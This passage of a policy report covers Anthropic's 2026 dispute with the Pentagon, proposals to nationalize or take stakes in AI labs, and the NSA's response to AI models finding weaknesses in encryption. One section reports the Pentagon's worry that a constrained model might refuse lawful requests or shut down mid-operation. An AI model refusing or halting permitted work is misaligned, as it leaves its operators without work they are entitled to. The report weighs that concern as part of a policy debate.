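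On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Appeals in both lawsuits could last for years.

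### The power to refuse

The government doesn't need to take over a lab to militarize AI, which opponents fear a state project would do. By February agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, all with Anthropic's consent. State direction would remove the company's remaining ability to decline a use. Researchers in a government project would have no contract to insist on. They could resign, though Aschenbrenner expected such a project to restrict even that. Amodei was able to publish his reasons the day before the deadline, but if the government also classified the work, the public might never learn what the researchers had objected to.

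The refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI said its own deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Anthropic did make the terms of military AI a public question and force the government to defend its conduct in court, which has some value but falls far short of preventing autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's first argument is about who should decide. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can stop paying for a war, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company's scruples also depend on who runs it. People who admire Anthropic's limits might feel differently if another lab's owner refused to let the army use AI to defend an ally. And if every supplier set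 its own limits, officers would have to remember different rules for each tool.

The Pentagon also needs to know that its tools will work. Katsas took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the Pentagon gets Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, but the next Claude still refuses some requests because of how Anthropic trained it, which officials could not fix by rewriting the contract.

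Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. The remaining dispute was over whether a company may decline to supply its product for a use that the law allows.

The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to supervise how the military uses a product it has bought, but weaker against one that would rather not sell, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and did. The word "lawful" also gives the executive branch a lot of discretion, because its own lawyers initially decide what the law permits. They considered the bulk collection of Americans' phone records lawful until Congress ended it. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have a better claim to represent voters than either Hegseth's clause or Amodei's moral judgment.

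Merging the labs would make a dispute like this much harder to resolve. While several labs compete, one company's refusal causes the military some delay and expense. If there were only one lab, its refusal would effectively be a veto, which no government would be likely to tolerate, even if the lab were still formally private.

Some people who want the labs secured against China supported Anthropic over the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond had proposed government data centers, and IFP, which published the plan for a national sprint to SL5. Dean Ball and Dwarkesh Patel also signed it. Retired senior officers filed another brief for Anthropic. Conservatives were split as well, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did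 Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying".

### From security to shares

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for immediate public release and offered first for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the NSA and NASA were reportedly using it. The government was now seeking Anthropic's help with national security, within seven weeks of calling the company a security risk.

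Mythos also revived talk of nationalization, including an April article in The Atlantic on the government's options for taking control of AI companies. The security argument for control is that if a model can break into important computer systems, its owner holds something close to a weapon, and governments don't usually leave such weapons in private hands. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, mocked the labs for inviting nationalization. He has a point, since a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell has partly made the case for someone else to hold it. But if governments seize labs for being candid about danger, labs will disclose less, and outside reviewers will have less information.

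By June the discussion had moved to public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. On June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public partners in the AI revolution, which he thought "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, linked the remark to anger among Trump's own supporters about lost jobs and the power of a few technologists. Neither Sanders nor Trump was mainly trying to protect model weights from theft.

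Trump's idea fitted an existing policy. The government had acquired stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The first was a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which made the government its largest shareholder. Klaassen describes these purchases as bids for control, unlike the bailouts of earlier crises. A stake in a frontier lab would also give the government a financial interest in the lab's success while government testers were deciding whether its models were safe.

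Adam Thierer argues against all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts outright ownership as "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships as "soft". He writes that both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition and experiment. He argues that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and would choose on political grounds. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His argument against government stakes is good, but it doesn't rule out mandatory security, because a duty to guard model weights could be a general regulation.

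On November 2, Ackerman (2026) made the opposite case from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calling for the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men who are embedding their companies in the security state while threatening everyone else's jobs. He sees the issue as whether the people or the owners are sovereign, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. The act does not give the government that power, and seizure without payment would violate the Constitution. Seizure would also hand AI to the same security agencies that Ackerman distrusts, unless a very different government carried it out.

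The proposals have little in common except that each would give the government more control. The last column below is a judgment about security.

| Proposal | Main motive | Would it help protect model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses | Control over military use | No |
| Government control after Mythos | Fear of what the model can do | Possibly, if the government guards it better than the lab |
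| Sanders's half share | Public ownership and a share of the wealth | Not by itself |
| Trump's "partnership" | A public share of the gains, and voters' anger | Not by itself |
| Ackerman's seizure | Taking power from the owners | Only if the new managers made it a priority |

Only the second of these is mainly about security, as was the request in S. 2938 for options to manage superintelligence. Voting rights and a share of the profits do nothing to keep out spies. A politician might still cite the threat of theft to justify a stake he wanted for other reasons, and a safety advocate who supported it would gain very little security.

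### What a seized lab might lose

A government that took over a lab could seize its weights, chips and buildings. But much of the lab's lead depends on what its researchers know, and jhallard argues that coercion would drive them away. A handful of people can make the difference between a leading lab and a mediocre one. Many researchers are already rich, many joined for a cause, and California law lets them move to a competitor at any time. Meta hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and, when jhallard wrote in early 2026, still hadn't caught up with the leading labs.

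In jhallard's scenario, the government first forces a lab to retrain a model. The staff comply, but they work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended, and the company has to reorganize. Investors begin to price in political risk just as bills for computing power come due. The government then guarantees the lab's debts in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. Customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Meanwhile China, which jhallard put about seven months behind, has had time to catch up.

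This is a thought experiment by one former employee, and several of its steps could fail. Patriotism might keep some staff, as it did many physicists during the Second World War, especially if a real emergency had prompted the takeover. Higher pay might keep others. But a quarrel like the one in February would make staff less willing to stay. Within three weeks of the ultimatum, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, so a government that seized one lab could not count on cooperation from staff at another.

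The objection is strongest against plans that need the lab to keep improving its models. If a government only wanted to stop a dangerous project, as MIRI might wish, it would not care if the researchers left, though it would have to worry about where they went. If it only wanted today's best model for the military, it could take a copy of the weights, but the model would be outdated within a year.

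The staff's bargaining power may not last either. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research, and jhallard concedes that this undercuts the whole argument. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one that depends on 15 executives supervising AI systems looks more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government has decades of experience managing. Researchers who want to set conditions on military use or a government takeover therefore have more power to do so now than they will once AI can do most of their work.

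## Intelligence agencies and AI code-breaking research, October to December 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a finished model. In the fall of 2026, another part of the government began to get involved in what the labs could research. Unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, and by December the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly considering security clearances for the people who did this work. If the agency goes ahead, this will be the frontier labs' first real test of partial classification, in which the government restricts one field and leaves the rest of AI research alone.

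### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name refers to AI in general, not only to systems far beyond human ability, because Trump has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI, keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests. It will also consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

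The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee held Clayton's confirmation hearing for the intelligence post in July, before the task force existed.

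Days before the announcement, Trump had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves. After the encryption story broke, Clayton, who oversees the NSA, said in a December 5 statement that it was critical for the labs to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord".

### What the models found

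Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. RSA is safe only as long as nobody can quickly split a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve systems depend on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies had already begun moving slowly to "post-quantum" standards, which use other mathematics.

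At first Anthropic published what its models found. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result put a working system at risk, so the company had little reason to keep either one secret.

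The discoveries that alarmed the NSA affected systems in use. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the federal post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

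The statement doesn't specify which systems are affected. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

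The public learned of this in a confusing order. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, which was unrelated to the secret findings. Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

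*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The joint statement and Clayton's, which the White House circulated together, were meant to calm people.

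Partial disclosure caused some of that panic, because people could see that officials were worried but could not check why. Saying nothing would probably have been worse. The NSA's advisory warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means, so every month that organizations put off the change adds to what a spy may eventually read. VandeHei dated the private talks between the labs and the administration to the summer. Since the labs won't say when they made the discoveries, outsiders cannot judge whether the government warned people quickly or withheld the news.

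### Conflicting accounts of the pause

The evidence for the reported pause in research is much weaker than the evidence for the discoveries. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story of December 6, also named Google and described rules that the agency was considering.

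| Claim | Who supports it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both labs, the NSA, British officials | Confirmed |
| The labs restricted access to the findings | Both labs | Stated publicly |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in several reports | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all did |
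| The NSA is considering new rules | The same two people | Unconfirmed |
| Officials rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, who names no source | Unconfirmed |

The dates also conflict. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had held off on such work since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. Wheatley put the order to halt in the week before the NSA's warning, but that date is probably a mistake because, according to the same article, Anthropic stopped in October.

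Anthropic's publication on November 30 is harder to explain if its cryptography research had stopped in October. The work may have been finished before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on systems in use. In the joint statement, the companies don't mention a pause and say they test models' cryptographic abilities before every release. "Pause" could therefore mean anything from a complete halt to a decision not to pursue one promising line of attack.

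OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming some arrangement. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called encryption a special case and said the government was right to decide that it should settle how such work was done and "who sees what when".

### Model reviews in secret

VandeHei's report went well beyond encryption. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without saying so. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and said it was unclear why officials kept it quiet.

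Some of this fits what officials had said openly. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and would play a key part in the government's voluntary testing program, but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei doesn't name the models, say how many there were or explain what "rejected" meant. Officials may have blocked a release or only persuaded a company to wait. Persuasion seems more likely because Trump's June order forbids agencies to require licenses or preclearance, but a company that sells to the government might find it hard to refuse.

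If the account is right, it should encourage people who want competent state review. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. That is a little unfair to the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI, but nobody else in government knows as much about codes. The NSA can also apparently delay a model that worries it, whereas Gyges complained that METR could not stop Anthropic from doing anything.

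The same facts support the fear of control without accountability. Outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company that made it. The second motive is plausible, since Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. Anthropic could fight that punishment because Trump and Hegseth had announced it on social media and in a formal order. A company whose model the NSA has delayed in private may prefer to stay silent, because a lawsuit would reveal to customers that a spy agency considers its product unsafe.

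The government could correct part of this without revealing anything useful to a thief. It could publish a yearly count of models reviewed, delayed and rejected, like the patent office's count of secrecy orders but with a general reason for each decision. Congress and the public would then at least know how much regulation there is.

### The case for clearances

Reuters' sources described three possible rules. People in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking findings first, and the companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish how widely the rules would apply or whether the government meant to make them compulsory.

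There is a good argument for treating code-breaking research differently from the labs' other work. Stolen training methods would help a rival build better models, but a practical attack on RSA would endanger banks, hospitals and private messages in every country, including the one that stole it. It would also expose encrypted messages that spies have already collected. Officials therefore have reason for one of the fears VandeHei reported, that China might steal the labs' work. Safety advocates have as much reason to worry about this as China hawks do.

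Clearances are also meant for secrets like these findings. A mathematical attack may be short enough for one person to remember and repeat, so locking up a file would not be enough. The restriction could be narrow, because "attacks on encryption in wide use" is a clearer subject for a law than dangerous training methods, which Congress would struggle to cover without covering much of computer science. Researchers could still publish about model safety, and METR could still test everything else.

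Even here the boundary would be hard to draw, because a model would find these attacks by being good at mathematics in general. VandeHei describes the labs as making progress on complex mathematics that *could help* break encryption. A rule that broad might cover much of number theory, which also interests people who don't work on codes. An official unsure whether a new theorem helps an attacker would be tempted to classify it.

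Clearances also do not protect the model itself. Anyone who stole the weights of an unreleased model that had found these weaknesses could ask it to find them again. Pausing research leaves fewer findings to steal, but a stolen model could still produce them. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models, which may matter more than restricting who can work on the mathematics.

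### Who could still do the work

Geo News notes that clearances generally go only to citizens, so American AI companies, which employ experts from many countries, would have to seek exemptions or give classified work to American staff. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

Nobody has published figures on how many of the labs' cryptographers are foreign. The Harrises heard an estimate that well over half of the leading labs' researchers were born abroad, but some of those researchers will have become citizens. Even citizens could wait months or years for a clearance, a long time in a field where the important results came from unreleased models.

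It would be easier to get security clearances for a small team than for a whole company, and the NSA reportedly asked for such a team. Anthropic already has a Top Secret facility clearance. But a lab cannot easily replace a particular cryptographer with a cleared U.S. citizen, because few people can tell whether a model's proposed attack is real. The people who know the work best would be excluded if they were not citizens.

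Those who could get a clearance might not want one, because a mathematician's career depends on publishing, and a year on the cleared team could mean having to submit papers for official review for decades afterwards. The sources told Reuters that researchers were already frustrated by the pause.

### Rivals doing the same mathematics

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts similarly argued that controls on research would harm national security.

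The discoveries support Soghoian's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reported that Google had made some similar progress. The two labs didn't say in their joint statement whether they had found the same weaknesses. But since several companies got this far within months of one another, a Chinese lab with a similar model could probably get there too.

One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic kept improving its models in other ways while this work was on hold, so the delay does not mean it lost two-thirds of its lead. Still, the 90-day figure helps show how much time secrecy might gain.

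If the American labs made their discoveries at the end of August, a date chosen only for illustration, Chinese labs 90 days behind would have reached the same point by the end of November, before the NSA had warned anyone. If the Chinese labs were seven months behind, as jhallard thought early in 2026, they would get there at the end of March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish critical systems first. Many other organizations will take longer.

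These dates could easily be too early. A lag in general ability is a poor guide to a lag in code-breaking, and those who know about a weakness may still lack the computing power to exploit it. Secrecy might therefore gain a year or more. But that time is useful only if people use it to replace the old encryption, which they would need to do whether or not the researchers had clearances.

### An agency that breaks and protects codes

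The NSA's legal power to impose these rules is doubtful, for much the same reasons it had to rely on requests in earlier disputes with cryptographers. Reuters could not determine which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has usually controlled cryptography exports, and employers have rarely had to require clearances for theoretical science. The rules would be the strictest American restrictions on cryptography since the failed controls of the 1990s.

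Cooperation could let the government classify research that it cannot classify now. If a lab's small team accepts an NSA contract or uses classified advice to check an attack, its later findings may become eligible for classification, even though the company began the research with its own money. Labs would be wise to settle in writing which findings remain theirs before they begin cooperating.

Giving the agency the first look raises a different problem. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness in RSA threatens the first job while helping with the second. Soghoian told Reuters that people never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". This distrust has a precedent in 2013, when, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the federal standards agency advised against using a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and that cryptographers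 suspected of containing a back door.

In this case the agency seems to have acted mainly defensively. VandeHei reported that it issued its December warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and followed it with specific guidance. But this evidence would also fit some months of secret exploitation before the warning, and giving the agency a first look with no deadline would leave that possibility open every time.

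### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people should be careful about disclosing discoveries but should not slow discovery itself. She welcomed closer coordination between the labs, the security agencies and academic cryptographers, and accepted that some findings should stay private while experts work out what they mean and how to repair the damage.

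Goldwasser argues that the research should continue because people trust a cipher when many experts have tried and failed to break it. A cipher that nobody has attacked might only look strong. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs, so stopping legitimate work would not stop an adversary. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on whose products people buy.

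The timing makes this more persuasive. Organizations are replacing their old encryption in a hurry, and a flaw in the new standards would do much less harm if it were found now than after everyone had adopted them. HAWK was a candidate for those standards when Claude weakened it. Goldwasser thinks the attack that Anthropic published in November needs a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists, but designers can still learn from it which mathematical structures to be careful with and how large to make their keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work (quoted in Willison, 2026). A pause that covered the new standards as well as the old would waste that opportunity.

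Officials could answer that every new code-breaking method is one more thing to steal, and that the labs probably cannot keep out a capable intelligence service. Goldwasser's position works only if the labs can protect their findings while continuing the research. That calls for better security around a small body of work. The government could provide or require that security without deciding who may do mathematics.

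Her distinction separates the three proposed rules fairly well. The judgments in the table are not hers.

| Proposed rule | What it might prevent | Main cost | Does it slow discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for researchers | Leaks by insiders | Excludes foreign experts | Yes |
| First look for the NSA | Publication before defenders are ready | The agency might exploit a flaw first | Not if it has a deadline |
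| Limits on commercial models | Customers using AI to develop attacks | Hinders people who test their own systems | Somewhat, outside the labs |

The labs have begun adding safeguards of the third kind. They could loosen these for known researchers, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos to people defending computer systems.

The NSA's first look at findings is the easiest of the three problems to fix. The government could set a deadline for the NSA to pass each finding to the people who maintain the affected systems, and let another agency see it at the same time as the NSA. VandeHei reported that the labs told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the federal encryption standards and does not break foreign codes.
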